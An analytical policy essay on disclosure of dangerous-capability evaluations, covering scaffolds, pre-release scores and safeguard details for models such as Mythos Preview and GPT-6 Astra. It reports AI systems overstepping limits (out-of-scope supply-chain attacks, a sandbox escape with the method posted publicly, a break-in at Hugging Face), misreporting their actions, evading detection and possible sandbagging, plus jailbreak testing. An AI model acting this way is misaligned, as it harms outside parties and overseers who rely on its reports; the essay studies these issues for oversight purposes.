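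OpenAI had found the cause in July, when Sol's low scores puzzled it. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves too, so the model repeatedly had to work out each game afresh. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth.

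Such scores easily mislead when they are reported without the method used to get them. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement but excludes the gain from changing the software.

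ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard scaffold compares models from different developers under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The second measurement is usually more important in a dangerous capability assessment, since a determined attacker will look for whatever works best. For example, a virology test whose scaffold kept wiping the model's memory could make a dangerous model look safe.

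### Reasons to keep elicitation secret

ARC Prize could publish the code for both scaffolds because a puzzle solver is harmless. Software that gets the best possible answers about dangerous viruses could help someone cause harm. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities in AI safety, notes that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, makes a similar point about sharing among national AI safety institutes. She recommends that the British and American institutes share evaluation standards and general testing software with their counterparts by default. She puts detailed evaluation methods, including the tasks and the means of elicitation, in a "gray area" where officials should decide case by case, because a leak could help malicious actors draw out the dangerous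 abilities that the tests revealed. She was worried about leaks from a small group of government bodies, and her concern applies more strongly to a document that anyone can download.

Publishing a scaffold also creates danger from models other than the one in the report. Someone who wanted to misuse Astra would have to get past OpenAI's safeguards, but they could run the scaffold with an open-weight model, which people can download and modify. AISI found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A scaffold that turns a leading model into a capable attacker might therefore do much the same for an open-weight model about six months later.

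Scaffolds can also have commercial value because, as OpenAI notes, developers tune them to each model's features and quirks. AISI was willing to pay for new agent scaffolds and announced a bounty for them in November 2024. Their value is probably short-lived, though, since the next model may need a different scaffold.

These arguments are strong for finished code and for prompts that an attacker could paste into a chatbot, but much weaker for general descriptions. The two settings that tripled Sol's score are ordinary features that OpenAI offers and recommends to its customers. Calling them a trade secret or a hazard would have protected nothing and hidden the main reason for the difference between 13.3% and 38.3%.

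### Graded access for outside evaluators

One response is to give evaluators more access than the public gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. The table gives the parts most relevant to elicitation.

| Level | Access to the model | Scaffold and settings | Developer's own tests |
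| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ask questions and read the output, including from versions without safeguards | The model's standing instructions, tools and permissions | Assertions about results and elicitation techniques |
| 2 | Also train it further and see the probabilities behind its output | Also how the tools are set up, and the settings for generating answers | Also a detailed description of the methods |
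| 3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also the architecture of the scaffold | Also full reports and transcripts |

At level 1, an evaluator would learn that Larkfield's scaffold includes a literature search. At level 2, she would learn how Larkfield configured the search and how much randomness it allowed in the answers. She would not see how the scaffold builds its prompts and manages the exchange with the model until level 3.

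Charnock and colleagues connect these levels to the EU Code, which calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. They think level 1 is the minimum under the Code, level 2 is the current state of the art, and level 3 goes beyond it. They expect level 2 to pose few serious security risks, and suggest that companies manage these risks with confidentiality agreements, restricted accounts and access through the developer's own servers. Companies may mix the levels, for example by giving deep access to a model but little information about how they built it.

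This scheme gives evaluators the scaffold's architecture surprisingly late, at level 3. Charnock and colleagues put it there because a leak could expose valuable methods and details that attackers could exploit. Yet they acknowledge that scaffolding can change performance significantly even when the model stays the same, and an evaluator at level 2 could retrain Larkfield's model and still not know how the scaffold got it to 68%. An evaluator doesn't have to read the scaffold's code to use it, though. Larkfield could let her run the scaffold on its servers, change the questions and the number of tries, and see how the score changes. OpenAI has already done something similar by giving METR a setup guide, written for outside assessors, for the scaffold of its coding agent, Codex.

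### What the public can have

The public needs less detail than an evaluator does, but enough to interpret the score. A developer can reasonably withhold the exact prompts and code if it publishes the kind of elicitation, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget, whether safeguards were off, and how the tester scored success.

Larkfield could report that it turned off the safeguards, gave the model a search tool limited to scientific papers, and allowed ten tries and up to two million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per question. It could add that two staff members read the transcripts for cheating and counted any they found as failure. An amateur couldn't grow a virus with this information, and a rival could have guessed most of it.

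The scoring rule matters because "ten tries" could mean that Larkfield counted a question as solved if any of the ten answers was right, or that the model had to choose one final answer. If the model has a one in ten chance of answering a hard question correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, it will be right at least once in ten tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). An expert who can recognise the right answer might benefit from all ten tries, but an amateur who can't tell the answers apart still has only a one in ten chance of picking a right one.

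Computing budgets are just as important. In a 2026 study of AI agents, AISI found that raising the cap on computing changed the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that agents could solve. Rivals may learn something about a developer's costs from the budget, so it is fair to publish only a rounded figure, but without any figure, a low score is nearly meaningless.

An exception is reasonable when the mere idea behind a new technique would help an attacker. The developer can then describe the technique publicly as "further training on specialist material" and explain it fully to an evaluator. Developers may need such exceptions more often as coding agents improve. In October 2026, AISI published a test of whether agents could re-create biological AI tools from limited published information. If an agent can do that, withholding a tool's code protects little when the public description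 is detailed enough to build the tool from.

### AISI's reports compared with this standard

AISI published results for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on December 1. Both reports cover cyberattacks on simulated company networks. The first column comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The second draws on the abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and on two accounts of the tests, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

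| Item | Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | A 32-step attack that would take people about 20 hours | A hardened network with no planted way in |
| Tools and access | Network access and explicit direction to attack | A security-testing machine with network access, no login details and no internet |
| Attempts | 10 | 12 for each Astra model, one of them incomplete |
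| Computing | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Median of 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Safeguards | Not stated | Off |
| Measure of success | Steps completed | Administrative control of the research systems |
| Result | 3 full completions, 22 steps on average | Success in every completed run |
| Exact prompts and scaffold code | Not in the post | Not in the abstract or these accounts |

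AISI therefore disclosed most of what the middle course requires. The clearest omission is that the Mythos post does not state whether Anthropic's safeguards were on. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute generally tests with some safety filters disabled, but readers of the post shouldn't have to look elsewhere for this. The post also includes almost nothing about the scaffold, even in general terms, so readers can't tell whether AISI used a simple one or spent weeks tuning it.

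Both reports describe their own weaknesses better. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment, but AISI explained that the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test did not properly measure what it could do with the machinery. In December the institute disclosed that a setup error had put the Astra models further inside the network than intended. According to Help Net Security, the institute also listed defences that were missing, such as a team responding to alerts. These disclosures make the results easier to interpret, and they give attackers little help because the network belongs to a fictional company.

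Having no product to protect makes it easier for AISI to be open, but it depends on companies for early access to their models. Thurnherr warned that companies might stop cooperating with an institute that shared too much. In September, AISI published unflattering findings about GPT-6 Astra, along with a fair amount about its own method, and its December tests still included OpenAI's models.

Those September findings also suggest an exception to the rule about withholding prompts. AISI tested whether Astra would attack targets outside its assignment. With its cyber classifiers off, Astra completed a simulated attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). When AISI reworded the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in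 scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others. It also often asked for permission. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval.

Readers can't interpret the 29.2% without knowing how clearly the first instructions ruled out those targets. A sentence about which systems are in scope wouldn't help an attacker, so testers should publish it word for word. They should do the same with the rules in METR's tasks, because the wording may affect how often a model cheats. Testers seldom have good reason to withhold prompts that tell a model what it may not do, though they do have good reason to withhold prompts that make it more capable.

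### Weak model or weak effort?

Sol failed every attempt at AISI's hardened network, and even a full description of the method wouldn't let outsiders tell whether the model lacked the ability or AISI never found the right way to use it. Help Net Security reports that the institute suggested better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI also described the Astra results as minimum capabilities. A failed test therefore proves much less than a successful one, which shows that a model can do something under the stated conditions.

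Testers can narrow the doubt by reporting scores at several token budgets. AISI did this for Mythos Preview, whose performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so readers know that the limit held the score down. A score that levels off is more reassuring, but only for the scaffold used. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, extra reasoning never brought Astra's score on the standard scaffold close to its score on the other one. Testers can check for this by also reporting results from a second scaffold, preferably one built by a different team.

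Elicitation also depends on how much time and access evaluators have. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they argue that short periods lead to shallow elicitation. The length of a test is easy to publish and hardly ever a secret. Charnock and colleagues also recommend letting evaluators train a model further, because this gives a more reliable estimate of the most it could do. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Examining the model's internal workings could help detect this, but at the time of their paper no outside evaluator had tried such access on a closed model.

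Developers' incentives make the problem worse. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 scaffold because a score of 7.8% looked implausibly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. Larkfield would have much less reason to investigate a surprisingly low virology score, since that score would let it release the model without stronger safeguards. Even a careful description of ten tries and a literature search can't show whether Larkfield stopped there because nothing else helped or because the low score suited it.

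Larkfield could partly answer this by running its secret scaffold on a harmless public test where other teams have published scores. If the scaffold scored far below theirs with the same model, readers would have reason to distrust the virology result. A good score would be less informative, because a scaffold that works well on puzzles may still work badly on biology. A better check would be to pay outside evaluators to try to beat the 68% score, give them several weeks and access to the scaffold, and publish the highest score they reached.

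## Capability scores published before release: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Readers learn little from even a full account of how a developer tested a model if the developer withholds the score. Larkfield might want to withhold its score until its new model is on sale. An amateur couldn't misuse a score of 68%, but a rival who saw it months before the launch would learn something about Larkfield's plans.

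### What rivals could learn

Suppose a law made Larkfield publish scores for its internal models every quarter. In March it reports 70% on a coding test where its best public model scores 55%. Rivals now know that Larkfield has a new model that is good at programming. If Larkfield usually launches a model about two months after its staff start using it, they can also guess the launch date. One rival might bring forward its own launch, and another might offer Larkfield's customers a discount for signing a year's contract in April. Some customers might put off buying Larkfield's current model. Engineers elsewhere would also learn that 70% is achievable, which would make it easier to get funding to attempt the same.

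Larkfield can't prevent any of this by redacting its methods, because rivals can draw these conclusions from the number and its date alone. The argument is better than most commercial objections to SB 53 because it identifies a specific loss and who would cause it. But it applies only until the model is on sale. Rivals can then test the model themselves, so the argument can't justify leaving a released model's scores out of its system card.

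In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues worry less about disclosing scores than about disclosing a model's family and the share of a company's in-house computing used to run its internal models. The family could reveal a new training run well before release, and the computing share could reveal how the company divides its resources. Charnock and colleagues object to regular scores because the tests are laborious and hard to run reliably.

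They still see good reasons to disclose all three. Outsiders who know a model's family can infer what safety training it probably had. The computing share helps them estimate what internal models can do, since a model often does better when it can use more computing power on a problem. Scores on tests of AI research and programming would show a sudden jump in ability.

News about computing could also start a race. If rivals learned that Larkfield had moved half its computing to internal research, they might feel forced to speed up their own. Unlike a lost sale, a race could harm people outside the industry, so the public might share this reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues consider the risk minimal because transparency also improves outside oversight. This answer is incomplete because better oversight of Larkfield would not slow down a rival alarmed by its figures. But secrecy may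 not prevent a race either, because companies that hear only rumours may assume the worst.

Charnock and colleagues prioritise four disclosures, which do not include the scores, the model family or the computing share. The only one about capabilities is a broad description of how internal models differ from public ones.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Both companies have told the public about a model's dangerous abilities before general release.

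| Date in 2026 | Model | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 24 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic lets its staff use an early version |
| March 26 | Claude Mythos Preview | The press reports on leaked drafts, and Anthropic confirms that it is testing a new model |
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic publishes scores and limits access to selected partners |
| August 7 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI announces a possible Critical cyber capability, without scores |
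| September 1 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI confirms the Critical level and publishes some scores |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI begins the rollout |

News of Mythos first became public by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a searchable online store. They included a draft announcement, which placed the model in a new tier above Opus, until then the company's largest. In the draft, Anthropic claimed much higher scores than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and described a cautious rollout starting with a small group of users. Anthropic blamed human error for the exposure.

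According to The Decoder, the drafts also described the model as very expensive to run and said Anthropic was working to make it more efficient before any general release. These details would probably interest a rival more than a benchmark score, because running costs affect the price and how soon Anthropic could sell the model widely.

Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview twelve days later, the company's first for a model it was not making generally available. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had produced only two working attacks on the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them reliably in a simplified version of the browser's environment. The card also reported results in mathematics, science and general programming,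 which mostly interest customers and competitors.

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners who maintain important software, mainly because of the model's cyber skills. It still considered documenting the model important while it developed its next generally available models and their safeguards. It did not publish details of the research advances behind the improvement, which it called "research-sensitive". Rivals could see these scores about two months before Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated June 9.

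OpenAI revealed much less at first. It said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds. A model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had reached its conclusion only the night before the announcement. It mentioned significant advances in coding and cybersecurity, but gave no scores, release date or information about the model's size.

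OpenAI's stated reason was that the public and the safety and security communities should know about a potential shift in capabilities. It also said in the post that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company gave the news first to a single outlet, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

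OpenAI published the scores more than three weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the test had leaked into the training data, so it built another from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two previously unreported flaws. OpenAI left further details for the system card at launch. Publishing the scores could reveal little about OpenAI's plans, since it had already announced that Astra was coming soon.

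### What voluntary disclosure proves

These cases make it hard to argue that a developer must always keep capability scores secret before release. Anthropic and OpenAI compete fiercely, and both judged that they could accept the disadvantages of publishing. Anthropic even published scores in coding, where a lead over competitors is particularly valuable.

But they don't show that a law could require the same on a fixed date without harming companies. Each company chose when to publish, and we don't see the scores that companies withheld because the timing was bad. Good results also help sell a model. Mythos Preview led its best competitor in 17 of 18 published comparisons, according to R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026), which notes that all the figures were Anthropic's own. A company whose new model had fallen behind would lose more by publishing, since its customers might start looking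 elsewhere before it could improve the model.

The Mythos leak is better evidence in one respect, because Anthropic did not choose it. The company still released the model to a small group, broadly as it had planned in the draft, and no reporting shows that it lost customers. However, outsiders can't know what rivals did with the information. Anthropic had also written the draft for publication and made its own announcement less than two weeks after the leak, so a leak six months before launch might have done much more harm.

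A company that chooses when to publish can also choose which results to publish. On September 1, OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model to date, meaning the one that best follows its developers' intentions. In one OpenAI test, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs without its normal safeguards, and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI reported that Astra completed unauthorised simulated supply-chain attacks far more often than Sol. The two tests measured different things, so both results may be right, but readers of OpenAI's post saw only the result that favoured Astra.

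A fixed schedule has a commercial advantage over voluntary announcements. If Larkfield reports every quarter, rivals can't infer from a report that a launch is near, as they might from a special announcement. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing scores every 90 days or at each major update to an internal model, whichever comes first. But if Larkfield published a report before the 90 days were up, rivals would know that something had changed.

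A quarterly schedule alone would be too slow. Six weeks passed between the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and its release to partners, and less than four weeks between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the rollout. Either sequence could fit between two quarterly reports. The best compromise is for the company to send the regulator an extra report immediately and inform the public in the next quarterly report, unless the model has crossed a threshold that people outside the company need to know about.

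### GPT-6.1 Astra, the model that OpenAI shelved

The public learned much less about Astra's planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 28, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release it in October because of internal test results. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the newspaper the details, and other outlets summarised its report.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when that was unsafe. It was also less likely than before to give up on difficult tasks. According to Jain, OpenAI had to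 balance persistence against the risk of unauthorised action.

The coverage described these results in words, without a score or the number of tests. "More deceptive" could mean that the model misreported its actions in 3% of runs instead of 2%, or in 40%. Readers also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had run the tests with safeguards on.

Without figures for GPT-6.1, people could easily confuse it with GPT-6. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* also described AISI's supply-chain tests, which were of GPT-6 Astra. It named the right model once, but then shortened both names to "Astra". AISI's December tests included a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but those results don't show how GPT-6.1 performed either.

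The commercial argument for secrecy is weaker for GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI had cancelled its October launch. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, so a coding score might still help rivals predict the next release. But the share of tests in which GPT-6.1 exceeded its authority would help them very little. OpenAI had already published results of this kind for Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and could have done the same for GPT-6.1.

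A more serious objection is that a duty to publish would punish OpenAI for being careful. The company tested its model, didn't like the results and cancelled the launch. If it also had to publish embarrassing figures, it might test less thoroughly next time. Charnock and colleagues describe a similar danger with governance, where a company may avoid examining its own practices closely if it must disclose what it finds. Larkfield could reduce this danger by giving a regulator the full results and the public a short summary with the main rates, so the objection doesn't justify withholding the results from everyone.

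### Publishing less than the exact score

Larkfield has several ways to protect its plans without keeping its results completely secret.

The simplest option is to delay disclosure, which Charnock and colleagues suggest for information about a model's family. They cite OpenAI's description of its mini and nano models as smaller, faster versions of its flagship. Nobody outside the company needed that information months before launch, but a customer deciding whether to trust the smaller models might want it once they were on sale.

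Larkfield could instead publish a statement that its model has crossed a threshold, roughly as OpenAI did on August 7. Readers would learn that stronger safeguards are due, and rivals would gain little. But readers couldn't check the statement, and "cannot rule out" is vague because it could describe a model that barely reaches the threshold or one far above it. OpenAI's later scores and description of Astra's attacks reduced both problems.

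A range, such as 60% to 70% for the virology score, reveals more than a statement of whether the score crossed a threshold, but less than the exact score. Larkfield should set its ranges before testing and place a boundary at every threshold, so that it can't choose a range afterward to obscure an unwelcome result.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview shows that a published range can leave an important question unanswered even when the developer isn't trying to hide anything. To find out whether its models were improving faster than before, Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one index and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier rate. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Because the range includes 2, readers can't tell whether the rate had doubled. This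 matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is compressing two years of progress into one.

Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold, partly because the company attributed the gains to human researchers. It acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly.

The index is a normalised measure, which expresses a result relative to something else. It lets Anthropic describe its progress without revealing the scores on its private tests, but outsiders can't recalculate it from public data. Anthropic also warns against comparing it directly with the public index from which it was adapted.

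Charnock and colleagues also suggest normalised figures for computing. Larkfield could report that the share of its computing going to internal models was 1.5 times as high as in January, without revealing how many chips it had. That would keep its computing budget secret but would not prevent a race, because the increase itself might alarm rivals. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that companies share such figures with outsiders under confidentiality agreements or report them privately to regulators.

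SB 53's confidential filing on internal use is one possible channel for these reports, and Measure 7.5 of the EU Code covers some equally sensitive technical information. Anthropic also gave external reviewers extra detail about the research behind Mythos Preview. A confidential review can still lead to a public report. Charnock and colleagues note that METR published a risk report in 2026 after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models.

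### When the public can't wait for the launch

Waiting until release to publish a score is reasonable if the danger starts with release, which is mostly true for Larkfield's virology score. An amateur can't ask the model about a failed virus culture until Larkfield gives people access to it. Someone could steal the model before then, so a regulator should know about the 68% score early, but the public loses little by waiting a few weeks.

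A model that can carry out cyberattacks may cause harm as soon as the developer's staff connect it to a network. In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that an unnamed, unreleased OpenAI model played a key role, along with Sol, and that OpenAI discovered the attack a week later. OpenAI has since deactivated the unnamed model. If developers only had to publish scores at release, the public might never see scores for a model that had already harmed an outside company.

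Anthropic had problems with early versions of Mythos Preview too. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told the model to escape from a restricted computer and send a message. The model succeeded, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Another early version published an internal user's code against the user's wishes. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions. It admitted that it had not known how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them. The public learned about the incidents on April 7, six weeks after internal use began.

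OpenAI now accepts that models can pose risks before release. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk, and discusses the risks of developing and testing models internally. In its September post, OpenAI also applied its safeguards against unauthorised actions to both internal development and public use.

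Most people would do nothing with an early warning about a model they can't use, but those who maintain browsers and operating systems could look for flaws sooner and prepare to release fixes faster. Anthropic's leaked draft gave a similar reason for offering defenders early access. Maintainers need to know that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software. They would probably act the same way whether it scored 75% or 83% on CyberGym, so the developer can warn them without publishing the score.

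An early warning may also attract thieves, who would learn from it that a model is worth stealing. A developer can reasonably take a few days to secure the model before issuing the warning, but it shouldn't wait for the marketing department to choose a launch date.

Larkfield should announce that a cyber-capable model has crossed a threshold before it starts using the model extensively inside the company. If it discovers this later, it should announce it within days. It can withhold the exact scores and the model's family until launch. Some models never launch, so the delay also needs a deadline, perhaps six months after extensive internal use begins. Under that rule, OpenAI could have kept GPT-6.1 Astra's coding scores private in September, but it couldn't have kept the model's rates of deception and unauthorised action private indefinitely by shelving it.

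## Safeguard details in the safety reports of Anthropic and OpenAI

A capability score shows how dangerous a model could be without safeguards. Once a developer sells a model that has crossed its capability threshold, the public depends on those safeguards. Larkfield can defend selling a model that scores 68% only if its classifier, identity checks and reviewers keep amateurs close to the 9%. Readers have good reason to ask how these safeguards work and how well, but attackers would want the same information.

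Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections in its safety policy. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI faced the same problem in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks. Both companies published descriptions of their safeguards but withheld some details.

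### What the two companies published

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a general account with few test results. Most of the figures are in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a redacted version of a longer internal document. OpenAI divided its material similarly. Its *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points about Astra and refers readers to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for the rest.

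Much of the testing concerned jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A universal jailbreak works on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kinds of safeguard | Classifiers that block answers immediately, slower checks afterwards, vetting of exempt users, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, rapid repairs | Training to refuse, classifiers, a second model that reviews flagged conversations, monitoring for unauthorised actions, account bans, vetted access |
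| Measured performance | Of 339 attackers who got past early classifiers on one question, four did so on all eight | Astra refused 91.5% of prompts in a cyber jailbreak test |
| Tests | A public challenge, invited attackers, internal and external testers | Automated attacks, tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, four private firms |
| Admitted limits | The tested classifiers differ from those in use; protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough | Monitoring is incomplete on some interfaces and can miss unauthorised actions |
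| Withheld | Details of the feared attacks, company secrets, information useful to attackers, preliminary analyses | Details of the feared biological attacks, other information useful to attackers |

OpenAI's overview has few of these figures. It calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks without giving a rate, so anyone who reads only the overview gets the conclusion without the evidence. But OpenAI did include the unwelcome finding that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, and that Astra sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection when testers told it to.

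Both companies withheld details of the biological attacks they feared most. Anthropic did not want to make attempts more likely, and OpenAI cited information hazards but showed its three scenarios to selected outsiders. OpenAI did publish its three cyber scenarios, including the disruption of industrial control systems, in terms too general to teach anyone how to carry them out.

Anthropic's redaction of "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement" is harder to justify. Neither SB 53, which became law later, nor the EU Code lists unfinished work as a ground for redaction. Early results can mislead readers, but a developer can label them as preliminary, as Anthropic did with results from one trial in an appendix to the public version.

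### How much attackers learn from performance figures

A safety report can disclose that a safeguard exists, how well it performs, how it works and where it currently fails. The Business Software Alliance's warning in California about a roadmap for bad actors applies very differently to each of these levels of detail.

An attacker learns that Larkfield has a classifier the first time it blocks a request, so Larkfield reveals almost nothing by disclosing that the classifier exists. Disclosing that less visible safeguards exist may even deter people. Anthropic disclosed that it pays firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and that it uses decoys to detect intruders on its own systems. Knowing that decoys exist would not help an intruder who didn't know which systems were decoys.

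Performance figures are a little more useful to attackers. Someone who reads that Larkfield blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 60% may choose the rival. But the comparison would also put pressure on the rival to improve, and an attacker could discover the difference by trying both products. A single rate doesn't reveal which requests get through. More specific figures are riskier, since a table of refusal rates for each virus would show an attacker where to concentrate. OpenAI published separate rates for biology and cybersecurity, which are broad enough to avoid this.

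Readers need to know some of the method to interpret a refusal rate. Two days before the release, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI explains in the system card that its attacking models had designed the prompts to defeat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. Astra may still be much better, especially as half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to create training data. But the gap of more than 30 points probably overstates the improvement, and publishing the explanation does not weaken OpenAI's security.

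The 91.5% also applies only to single prompts and to the model without its classifiers. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the classifiers would stop many of them, but the calculation shows why a developer should report results for repeated attacks. OpenAI reported such results from a separate test, which the model passed only if it withstood every attempt.

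Different tests can also give very different refusal rates. Without its production classifiers, Astra refused 98.2% of OpenAI's prompts about severe biological misuse. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards on its own requests, and OpenAI reports that this version refused 82.9% of those SecureBio thought it should refuse. The two tests used different requests, and an answer that SecureBio counted as a failure was not necessarily dangerous. Still, a report that gave only the 98.2% rate would be much more reassuring than one that gave both.

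SecureBio also found that Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for Sol. Developers should publish this figure too, since a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on dangerous requests.

### Why claims about safeguards need evidence

Once a model is released, outsiders can use it to partly check a developer's claim that it is too weak to be dangerous. If the developer instead claims that the model is dangerous but well protected, outsiders have to try to get past the safeguards, and they may lose their accounts for trying. Transparency advocates can therefore argue that an untested claim of strong safeguards most needs evidence. Charnock and colleagues, writing about internal models, ask developers to disclose whether and how they have stress-tested their safeguards, even if the sensitive details go only to trusted outsiders.

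Anthropic's report shows how much evidence a developer can publish. In its public challenge, people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model guarded by early classifiers. The four who got all eight answers each needed at least an estimated 33 hours and averaged 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited attackers spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that gave detailed answers to most of the questions.

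Anthropic then explained why these results might not apply to the product. The product's classifiers were smaller than the tested ones, and Anthropic had set them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to get past. Real attackers might ask easier questions and would improve with practice. A reader who saw only "at least 33 hours" could easily mistake it for a measurement of the product.

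The report also includes average scores that let readers check one of Anthropic's conclusions but wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. Anthropic graded the jailbroken answers for relevant detail, compared them with answers from a model without restrictions, and wrote that the unrestricted model scored "consistently much higher". Its table supports this for seven of the eight questions, but on the second, the jailbroken answers averaged 4.8 points and the unrestricted ones 4.4. Anthropic also acknowledged that attackers probably moved on once they reached the passing mark, which would make jailbreaks seem to degrade answers more than they do.

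Tests can't prove a safeguard is strong, since the next attacker may find something new. That is a reason to report who attacked the safeguards, for how long and with what access. OpenAI reports that four private firms found no jailbreaks that met its criteria for severity. It describes their access in some detail but doesn't name the firms or say how many hours they worked, and without the hours readers can't judge how thorough the search was.

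### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Designers can then let other experts look for mistakes, and if the key leaks, they can replace the key without inventing a new cipher. People who want AI developers to publish how their safeguards work can appeal to this principle and argue that a filter is bad if it is safe only while nobody understands it.

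The usual reply is that an AI filter has no key in Kerckhoffs's sense. A developer trains it on examples, and the filter learns a statistical boundary between requests to block and requests to allow. It will misclassify some requests, and keeping a key secret can't remove those mistakes. Even if the filter's learned parameters count as its key, an attacker can learn about the boundary by sending requests and seeing which get through. A wrong guess at the key of a good cipher doesn't reveal how close the guess was.

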